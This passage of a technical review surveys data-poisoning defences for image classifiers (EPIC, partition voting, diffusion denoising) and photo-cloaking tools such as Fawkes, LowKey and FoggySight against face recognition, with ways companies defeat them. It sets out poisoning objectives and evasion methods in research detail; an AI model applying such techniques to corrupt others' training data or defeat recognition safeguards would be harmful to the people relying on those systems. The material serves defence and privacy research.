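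Han and colleagues measured attack success rates of 5% to 10% when they used EPIC against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. EPIC dropped about 20,000 of the 50,000 pictures, but fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons on average. Dropping the same number of pictures at random would have removed about 200 poisons, so most of the poisons evidently did not have isolated gradients. EPIC may still have dropped the few poisons that mattered most, but the unexplained fall in accuracy also occurred in these tests, so part of EPIC's apparent success may have another cause.

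Losing so many pictures does more harm when the dataset is small. De Gaspari and colleagues used EPIC on their 500 fine-tuning pictures. No attack succeeded, but accuracy dropped from 89% to between 70% and 74% with the milder settings, and to 33% or less with the strictest. They say their results differ from the original ones because the original experiments used a much larger fine-tuning set. Neither team tested an attacker who knew the victim would use EPIC.

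### Guarantees from voting

Some defences come with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the classifier's answer. The proof covers every such attack, including those researchers haven't tried and those designed with full knowledge of the defence.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k separate parts and trains one network on each. It assigns each training picture to a part using only that picture's content, such as the sum of its pixel values. The networks then vote on the label of a new picture, and the most common label wins. An attacker who adds one poison therefore changes only one part and can affect only one vote.

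Suppose "bird" gets 700 votes and the runner-up, "dog", gets 399. An attacker who adds 150 poisons can reach at most 150 networks. In the worst case, all of these switch from "bird" to "dog", and "bird" still wins by 550 to 549. In general, if n_c networks vote for the winning class c, the answer is safe against

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

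added or removed pictures. The classes are numbered, and the extra 1 accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower number. The brackets mean rounding down.

Altering a picture already in the dataset counts as two changes, because the altered picture may move to another part, so that one network loses the original and another gains the poison. The 700 votes are therefore safe against 150 added poisons, but only against 75 that replace clean pictures.

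Many networks are needed for a large margin, but each then has fewer pictures to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10:

| Networks | Pictures per network | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half of test pictures withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |

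The last row has no figure because the vote classifies fewer than half of the test pictures correctly. An ordinary network trained on all the data gets over 90% right, so the defender loses more than 20 percentage points of accuracy in exchange for a guarantee against nine changes, or four altered pictures. The usual attack alters 500 pictures, and a guarantee against that many would need at least 2,000 networks, each trained on about 25 pictures, even if all of them voted for the same class.

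The defence works much better on easier tasks. On MNIST's handwritten digits, 1,200 networks reached 96% accuracy, and the predictions for at least half of the test pictures could withstand 448 changes to the training set. Levine and Feizi also have a version for attackers who change only labels. On CIFAR-10 it tolerates 392 false labels for at least half of the test pictures, with 89% accuracy, but it offers no guarantee against clean-label poisoning because it assumes the training pictures are unaltered.

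*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each picture contribute to several networks in a controlled way, which gives somewhat stronger guarantees. Run-off election, a later voting method, cut the success rate of gradient matching to 10% in the comparison by Hong and colleagues, but it required 250 networks and reached only 70% accuracy. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool networks trained on clean data.

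Voting schemes may have little room to improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how many poisons any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of that limit when it uses the learning method that needs the least data. Further progress would then have to come mainly from networks that learn well from fewer pictures.

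### Guarantees from denoising

Hong and colleagues add random noise to every training picture, then remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's small alterations, so that the diffusion model restores the picture without them.

To get a guarantee, the defender repeats this many times with fresh noise, trains a network on each version of the data, and lets the networks vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of the networks agree, where p is more than half, then with high probability the answer is safe against any alteration of the training set smaller than

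$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, 84% agreement gives a radius of about 0.25, and 99.9% agreement gives about 0.77.

These radii are tiny because they limit the total change to the whole training set. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 16 out of 255, that picture alone moves by (16/255) × √3072, or about 3.5. Even the radius of 0.77 therefore doesn't cover one poison at full strength, let alone 500. Levine and Feizi had raised the same objection to an earlier guarantee based on adding noise to the training data. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks to calculate their guarantees. Each network took only 15 seconds, so the total was 1.7 GPU-days. Accuracy ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot.

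Denoising works much better in practice than the guarantee suggests, even with a single network and no vote. In transfer learning with σ = 0.1, Bullseye's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. For gradient matching against networks trained from scratch, success fell from 65% to 9%, and accuracy from 92.3% to 86.5%. Raising σ to 0.25 reduced success to 3% but also reduced accuracy to 72%. Starting from a network pre-trained on a large set of other pictures recovered 7 of the 20 points of lost accuracy.

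How well denoising works depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. When Hong and colleagues limited the total change to each picture instead of the change to each pixel value, denoising with σ = 0.1 lowered the success rate of gradient matching only from 71% to 54%.

The researchers acknowledge that the defence performs much better in their tests than they can prove. Either the guarantee is too cautious, or existing attacks are much weaker than they could be. The tests don't show which, because none of the poisons was designed to survive denoising. The researchers ask others to test new attacks against this defence.

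### Checking the most vulnerable inputs first

Someone who can't apply a strong defence to every picture can reserve the most laborious checks, such as having a person confirm the classifier's answer, for the riskiest ones. Xu and colleagues developed measures of vulnerability that can help identify these pictures. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeed more often on the pictures that are hardest for clean networks to learn, so an hour spent checking those should prevent more successful attacks than an hour spent on others.

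The voting margin also ranks pictures by how well they are protected. With 50 networks, a picture whose top label wins by 40 votes to 5 is safe against 17 added or removed training pictures, while a picture whose label wins by 25 to 22 is safe against only 1. A defender could use the fast, accurate network for most pictures and send those with narrow margins to a person. Unlike the measures by Xu and colleagues, the margin comes with a proof, and the defender can calculate it without a clean copy of the training data.

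Attackers usually choose a target for what it shows, so it may not be among the pictures that are easiest to attack. Xu and colleagues' main measure also predicts little about how well gradient matching works on ordinary pictures, so checking only the pictures it flags would leave many possible targets unprotected. But networks trained on clean data misclassify the flagged pictures more often than others, so checking them would catch ordinary mistakes even if nobody had poisoned the data.

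## Whether poisoning can protect personal photos from face recognition

Companies such as Clearview AI and PimEyes have copied billions of photos from the web, and their customers can upload a picture of a stranger to find more pictures of the same person. To defend against this, people can alter their own photos before posting them, using methods similar to clean-label poisoning. The person who alters the photos is then the attacker, and the company that scrapes them is the victim.

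This attacker can alter only pictures of one class, their own face, but they may control most of that class. The usual attacker on CIFAR-10 alters a tenth of the base class. The goal is much harder, because the system has to fail to recognize the person in every future photo, including some from cameras they never notice.

### Hiding a picture from its own class

Huang and colleagues tried something similar with MetaPoison, in an experiment they call self-concealment. They altered pictures of birds so that a network would give a target bird any label except "bird". If p is the network's confidence in the target's true class, the attacker minimises

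$$-\log(1-p),$$

which is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and only 0.1 when p is 0.1. The poison budget was 10%, which on CIFAR-10 is a whole class, so the victim networks never saw an unaltered bird in training. All 20 networks misclassified the target bird. In the same test with an airplane, 95% of the networks misclassified the target.

Huang and colleagues suggest that people could submit altered photos of themselves to a face identification system to avoid being recognized later. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they made the poisons for one known picture, and such poisons often fail on other views of the same object. The models they attacked also learned ten broad classes from scratch, whereas large face recognition systems usually don't train on the people they identify.

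### How a face recognition system finds a match

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) describes how a company's face recognition system works. The company has a feature extractor, trained on many faces, that places photos of the same person close together in feature space. It runs every scraped photo through the extractor and stores the features with a name or a web address. When a customer submits a new photo, the system computes its features and returns the stored photos with the closest features. To add another person, the company only has to store a photo of them.

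Altered photos therefore corrupt the stored references without changing the extractor. In this respect they resemble adversarial examples, which cause errors in an already trained network. Researchers still call the method poisoning because the altered photos go into the company's data and the new photo is unaltered.

In a toy example with two features, a street camera takes a photo of Alice, and the extractor places it at (1, 1). Alice has altered the two photos of herself that she posted.

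| Stored photo | Features | Distance from the new photo |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, altered | (6, 5) | 6.4 |
| Alice, altered | (7, 4) | 6.7 |
| Bob | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Carol | (1, 5) | 4 |

The system returns Bob. If a friend then posts an unaltered photo of Alice with features (1, 2), that photo is at a distance of 1 and the system returns Alice. This would happen even if she had posted a hundred altered photos, because the system uses only the closest photo. Alice's protection also depends on other people being in the database. If it contained only her altered photos, the system would return Alice unless it rejected matches beyond a certain distance.

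### Fawkes

The best-known protection tool is Fawkes, which people had downloaded over 500,000 times by April 2021. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, call its alterations cloaks. The tool works in three steps:

1. It takes several strangers from a public collection of faces and averages the features of each one's photos. It then picks the stranger whose average lies farthest from the user's own photos.
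2. It pairs each of the user's photos x with a photo s of the stranger and looks for a change δ that moves x close to s in feature space:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(f(x+\delta),\ f(s)\big), \qquad \text{with}\quad d(x,\ x+\delta) < \rho .$$

3. The user posts only the altered photos and removes their name from pictures that friends have posted.

Here d measures how different two pictures look to a person, and ρ is the largest difference allowed. The second step is a feature collision for each photo the user wants to share.

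Shan and colleagues assume that the company trains a classifier on the scraped photos. The classifier then learns to associate the user's name with features like the stranger's, so it will probably label a new, unaltered photo of the user as whichever other person has the most similar features. The protection works better when the classifier is trained to recognise many people. In one test, the classifier failed to recognise 68% of new photos when it was trained on two people and over 99% when it was trained on more than six.

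When the user and the company used the same feature extractor, the protection rate was 100%. Cloaks made with one ordinary extractor shifted the features much less in another. Shan and colleagues therefore made cloaks with adversarially trained extractors, which raised protection rates to at least 95% for every combination they tried. These cloaks also gave 100% protection when the company trained its network from scratch.

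The researchers then stored 50 altered photos of one of themselves with three commercial services and tested the services on 32 unaltered ones. Ordinary cloaks protected all of the test photos on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and none on Face++, a Chinese service. Cloaks made with the adversarially trained extractor protected all 32 photos on all three services.

The protection rate fell below 39% once unaltered photos made up more than 15% of the user's pictures in the training data. To counter this, the user can open a second account under another name and fill it with pictures of someone else, altered to have features like those of the user's real photos. A classifier trained on both accounts has to divide that region of feature space between two names. This kept the protection rate above 87% with up to 31% of the user's photos unaltered, but the user had to know the company's feature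 extractor. With one set of pictures meant to work on any of four extractors, the rate stayed above 65%.

### When the company trains on the altered faces

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, tested a simpler way to protect a whole class. They take a network that has already learned from clean pictures, with weights θ*, and pair each class y with a wrong class g(y). They then alter every picture x of a protected class so that the network assigns it to the wrong class:

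$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\ \theta^*),\ g(y_i)\big).$$

The altered pictures keep their correct labels, but an altered picture of Alice contains features that the network associates with Bob. Training on it is therefore much like training on a picture of Bob labelled "Alice". An unaltered photo of Alice lacks those features.

On WebFace, a collection of about 500,000 photos of about 10,000 people, this reduced accuracy on protected people from 86% to 8% with ε = 8. Unlearnable examples, an earlier method, reduced it to 16%. This is much better evidence about faces than the self-concealment experiment, since the networks failed on new photos in general. But it applies to companies that train a classifier on the people they want to identify. Fowl and colleagues see social media companies as likely users, because a platform could alter all the photos it hosts before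 anyone scrapes them.

### LowKey

LowKey is a web tool that Cherepanova and colleagues designed for systems that match photos to stored ones. It doesn't use a stranger's face as a guide. It simply moves the altered photo x′ as far as possible from the original x in the feature spaces of n surrogate models. Apart from a scaling factor, it solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|f_i(A(x)) - f_i(A(x'))\|^2 + \|f_i(A(x)) - f_i(A(G(x')))\|^2\Big) - \alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x').$$

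A finds the face, crops and straightens it, and shrinks it to 112 × 112 pixels, as real systems do before extracting features. G blurs the altered photo. Including a blurred copy makes the alteration smoother and harder for a company to remove by blurring. LPIPS measures how different the original and altered photos look, so the last term limits visible damage. LowKey uses four surrogates, made by training each of two network designs with each of two methods.

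Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on FaceScrub, the collection of celebrity photos, by altering the stored photos of 100 randomly chosen people. The table gives the share of these people's new photos that each service recognised. In the middle row, a new photo counts as recognised if any of the 50 closest stored photos shows the right person.

| Service and measure | LowKey | Fawkes | Unaltered photos |
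|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 0.6% | 77.5% | 93.7% |
| Amazon, 50 closest | 2.4% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 0.1% | 74.2% | 90.5% |

The Fawkes figures in this table show far less protection than the 100% that Shan and colleagues reported for the same two services. Their test involved one person and 50 stored photos, while Cherepanova and colleagues' test involved 100 people in a much larger database. The latter used the published Fawkes program at its highest setting, so weak settings don't explain the gap. The larger test is the better guide to what an ordinary user could have expected. Fawkes gave almost no protection by the measure in the middle row, which matters because police often work from a list of possible matches.

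### Decoys from other people

Neither tool helps much if unaltered photos are already in the company's database. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) proposes that volunteers hide those photos among decoys, which are photos of the volunteers altered so that the extractor places them near the protected person's features. In the toy example, a volunteer called Dan could post a photo of himself altered to have features (1, 1.5). It would be closer to Alice's new photo than her own unaltered one is, so the system would return Dan.

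The volunteers have to decide where to put the decoys. Evtimov and colleagues compared several choices on 19 people with 50 photos each:

- If all volunteers aimed at the same photo of the protected person, the closest match was still the right person in 80% to 90% of searches.
- If each volunteer aimed at a randomly chosen photo of that person, this fell to about 20%.
- Aiming at the average of the person's features worked less well for the closest match, but needed fewer decoys to push the person's photos out of the 50 closest.

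With access to the company's extractor, the volunteers needed two to four decoys for every unaltered photo. Without that access, Evtimov and colleagues used 36 decoys per unaltered photo, and a perturbation bound over 12 times as large, to bring recognition by Microsoft's service below 10%. At that rate, someone with 20 unaltered photos online would need 720 decoys. These should come from many volunteers, because if one volunteer supplied most of them, the system would usually misidentify the protected person as that volunteer, who might then suffer whatever the searcher had planned for the protected person.

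Evtimov and colleagues think the scheme can give people plausible deniability, since a search would return many different names. They say it isn't sufficient for anyone who must avoid discovery. When the volunteers aimed at random photos, the 100 closest matches still always included at least one photo of the right person.

### The company moves second

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that better tools for altering photos cannot solve the problem. Earlier work treated protection as a game with one round, in which the user alters some photos, the company trains on them, and the user wins if the system misidentifies a new photo. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a game with many rounds. In each round, the user posts new photos altered with the latest tool, and the company adds them to those it already has. Both sides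 may change their methods between rounds, but the user cannot change a photo that the company has already copied.

Suppose Alice alters the photos she posts in 2020 with one tool and those she posts in 2021 with a better one. In 2022, the company finds an extractor that resists only the first tool. The company can discard the 2021 photos and recognise her from the 2020 ones, because adult faces change slowly enough that a system can recognise someone at 30 from photos taken at 20. Alice is therefore protected only if every batch of her photos fools every extractor the company will ever use.

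To test this, the researchers used over 50,000 FaceScrub photos of 530 people. In each trial, one person altered all of their stored photos, which were 70% of that person's photos, and the system tried to recognise the other 30% by finding the closest stored photo. They repeated each experiment 20 times, with a different person each time, and averaged the error rates. They tested LowKey and two versions of Fawkes, 0.3 from July 2020 and 1.0 from April 2021.

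#### A company that adapts

Anyone, including the company, can use a public protection tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran photos of 265 people in the FaceScrub dataset through the tools, then trained an extractor for 500 more steps to recognise these people in both altered and unaltered photos. They did not need to know how the tools worked.

Before this extra training, the extractor failed on 55% to 77% of new photos of people who used one of the tools, compared with 8% for people without protection. Afterwards, it failed no more often on users of the tools than on the average person. All three tools were part of the extra training, so the experiment didn't test the extractor against a tool that the company had never seen.

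A company can also look for altered photos and discard them. A detector trained on 25 people's pictures recognised photos of 20 other people altered with LowKey or the strongest setting of Fawkes, with 99.8% precision and recall for each. A detector trained only on Fawkes also found 99.8% of LowKey photos, but one trained on LowKey found 44% of Fawkes photos. Detection could harm users, for example if the police took an interest in people who try to hide.

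#### A company that waits

The company may not even need to know the tools exist. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the same photos through extractors that nobody had trained to resist the tools. These included MagFace, a face recognition model from March 2021, and CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in January 2021 and that the researchers adapted to faces themselves. The table gives error rates where they reported numbers and describes the other results in words.

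| Feature extractor | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace (surrogate for Fawkes 0.3) | 55% | 73–77% | 73–77% |
| Celeb1M (surrogate for Fawkes 1.0) | little effect | 100% | protects |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | little effect | protects | protects |
| MagFace | little effect | fails | protects |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | little effect | fails | 16% |

LowKey only doubled the adapted CLIP's error rate, which was about 8% on unprotected people. CLIP recognises faces slightly less accurately than the best specialised extractors. A company that doesn't want to lose accuracy on everyone to defeat a few users can run MagFace first and use the more resistant extractor only when MagFace is unsure. This combination was at least as accurate on ordinary photos as MagFace alone, and it sent fewer than 2% of them through both extractors.

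Switching to a newer tool does not restore protection. When a user had altered half of their photos with Fawkes 0.3 and the other half with Fawkes 1.0, the error rate on Celeb1M was 6%, compared with 100% when all the photos were altered with Fawkes 1.0. The old photos were close enough to the user's real features to give a match. As in the toy example, a single unaltered photo also greatly reduced the protection of every tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that it is already too late for most people, since a company could limit itself to photos posted before the first of these tools came out.

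The face experiments are weaker evidence than they first appear that protection fades with time. Fawkes 1.0 came out a month after MagFace, and LowKey came out in the same month as CLIP, so the failures show only that the tools transferred poorly to existing models they had not used as surrogates.

Another experiment in the same paper does address time, though with ordinary objects instead of faces. The researchers altered ImageNet test pictures to fool four networks that were available in 2015, with ε = 16. None of those four then had the right answer among its five most likely classes for any picture. For later networks, the share of altered pictures with the right answer among the top five rose:

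| Network | Year | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 93% | 36% |
| Dual Path Network | 2017 | 95% | 58% |
| ResNeSt-101 | 2020 | 96% | 70% |
| Vision transformer | 2020 | 97% | 86% |

The transformer works differently from the 2015 networks, which may explain part of its resistance. But the older alterations also lost much of their effect on ResNeSt-101, a convolutional network like the original four, so the change of design is not the only cause.

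### What the argument leaves open

The argument depends on the company keeping old photos and on some future extractor resisting the alterations in them, so it does not prove that every alteration will fail. The second assumption is a forecast, though a reasonable one while computer vision keeps improving.

A person might still want temporary protection. LowKey protected its users from MagFace, and a company using MagFace would have failed to identify them if it neither adapted nor looked for a better extractor. But users can't check which extractor a company has, so they can't tell when the protection ends. The company may also keep the new photos it failed to identify. It could search stored footage of a demonstration again a few years later with a better extractor, so temporary protection is useful only if later identification would do no harm.

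Partial protection also weakens when a camera takes several photos of the same person. Suppose a system recognises 30% of a person's new photos, and a camera takes five of them. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Photos from the same camera tend to be recognised or missed together, so the real chance would be lower, but a 70% protection rate still offers much less safety than it seems to. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry most about people who would have kept their photos offline but now post them because they trust the tool.

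Secret randomness might stop a company from adapting. Each user's copy of the tool would draw a secret key and alter photos in a way that depends on it. The company could still run the tool with thousands of its own keys and train an extractor on the results, so the designers would have to ensure that this training doesn't help the extractor resist alterations made with Alice's key. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this an open problem and say that existing tools don't attempt it. Even if someone solved it, a company could still wait for a better extractor, which would work without the keys.

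The researchers also point out limits of their tests. They used carefully selected photos, and only one person at a time altered pictures. Both choices may have helped the company. But they counted only the closest match, which favours the user when a searcher can look through a list of matches.

### How the toolmakers see it

Shan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof. They said a later workaround could expose photos it once protected, and they expected cloaks to evolve along with recognition systems. The 2021 update fits that expectation, since it added protection against a newer extractor. But it could only help with photos that people had not yet posted, which is the objection Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raise.

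Evtimov and colleagues thought that companies were unlikely to deploy resistant extractors at scale, because resistance usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photos. Combining MagFace with a second extractor largely avoids this problem. In the game with many rounds, decoys have one advantage over the other tools, because volunteers can add new ones after the company changes its extractor. But volunteers would have to do this after every change, and a company could avoid decoys entirely by using only photos from before the first ones appeared.

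In a more recent reply, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Protego*) accept that training an extractor on altered faces may weaken the protection, but consider it impractical for a large search engine because someone would have to label the faces by hand. This objection does not apply to the company that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe, because it starts with public photos of celebrities whose names it already knows and makes the altered versions itself.

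### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Recent tools are faster and easier to use. Fawkes and LowKey compute a new alteration for every photo, while several newer tools compute one mask per person and add it to all of that person's photos. Wang and colleagues store the mask as a flattened map of the face and bend it to fit the pose and expression in each picture. This takes 93 milliseconds per photo on a fast graphics card and also works for video.

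Wang and colleagues also found that earlier masks move all of a person's photos away from the original features, but often to the same place. If a searcher starts from an altered photo, the system easily finds the other altered ones. They therefore also push the altered photos away from each other, by maximising the determinant of the matrix of similarities between them. For two photos with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², so it rises from 0.19 to 0.99 as the similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

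They measured recall, which is the share of a person's K stored photos that appear among the K closest matches. With 20 protected celebrities from FaceScrub and an extractor that the tool had not used as a surrogate, the recall was:

| Stored photos and new photo | Recall |
|---|---|
| Both unaltered | 71.7% |
| Only one side altered | at most 1.1% |
| Both altered | 18.1% |
| Both altered, without pushing photos apart | 78.5% |

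A mask without the extra step was therefore worse than no protection when both sides were altered. But a recall of 18% may still be enough to identify someone. At that rate, a search for one of the celebrities, who had 92 stored photos, would return about 17 of them. The mask lowered recall from 98% to 34% against MagFace, which had defeated Fawkes 1.0, when both sides were altered.

*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceCloak, a tool that needs only one photo from the user. FaceCloak generates eight synthetic pictures of the same person with different poses and lighting, and computes a mask that works on all of them. The mask moves the features towards the least similar face in a database and away from the most similar one. It changes most pixel values by at most 8, but by up to 32 around the eyes, nose and mouth and in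 areas of fine detail, where noise is harder to see.

In tests on two collections with 500 protected people each, FaceCloak's average protection rate across six recognition models was between 81% and 88%, depending on the collection and the surrogate. The rate was between 75% and 83% when a correct answer anywhere in the five closest matches counted as recognition. These tests used an altered photo to search for unaltered ones. With a scraped database, a camera supplies an unaltered photo and the stored ones are altered, so the rates may not be exactly the same.

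Researchers have also tested whether a company could remove the alterations. Wang and colleagues tried blurring, median filtering, JPEG compression and resizing, and recall hardly changed. *AEGIS* (2025), which protects three-dimensional models of faces, tests 49 transformations, including neural networks that restore damaged images of faces. After these transformations, a recognition system confirmed the person's identity in 0.44% of comparisons on average. With a less visible version of the protection, the rate was 4.8% on average and 15% after the strongest cleaning procedure.

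These results suggest that simple cleaning won't remove a strong alteration. They are weaker evidence that the alteration would work against a company that trains its extractor on altered faces, a method that defeated the older tools without removing anything. Checking whether a new tool's protection will last would require training an extractor on faces altered by that tool, and even a good result would apply only to the extractors that exist today.

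Other recent projects focus on making the tools more acceptable to users. *AuraMask* (2026) is a system for developing filters that hinder recognition and look attractive, and *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) addresses reversible protection.

### The legal alternative

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation against invasive face recognition more than they need better tools. Smart (2021) similarly argues in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* that if the law banned a particular use of face recognition, nobody would have to evade it. Smart also says public pressure has had some effect. Several major companies stopped selling face recognition technology in June 2020, after researchers showed that several systems performed poorly on people with darker skin and after the public and employees protested.

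Laws can protect photos even after it is too late for any tool to do so. A regulator can order a company to delete pictures it collected years ago, whether or not they were altered, and to stop using the features it computed from them. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras.

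Enforcement is the main difficulty, since a company can scrape photos from countries where it has no office. Wang and colleagues note that some jurisdictions have demanded the removal of their citizens' data, but that the lack of international agreement hinders enforcement. They present their tool as something individuals can use in the meantime.

The law could also make such tools more effective. Evtimov and colleagues suggest requiring companies to disclose their recognition models, because volunteers who know the extractor need far fewer decoys. That would help only until the company changed its extractor, so volunteers would need access to each new model.
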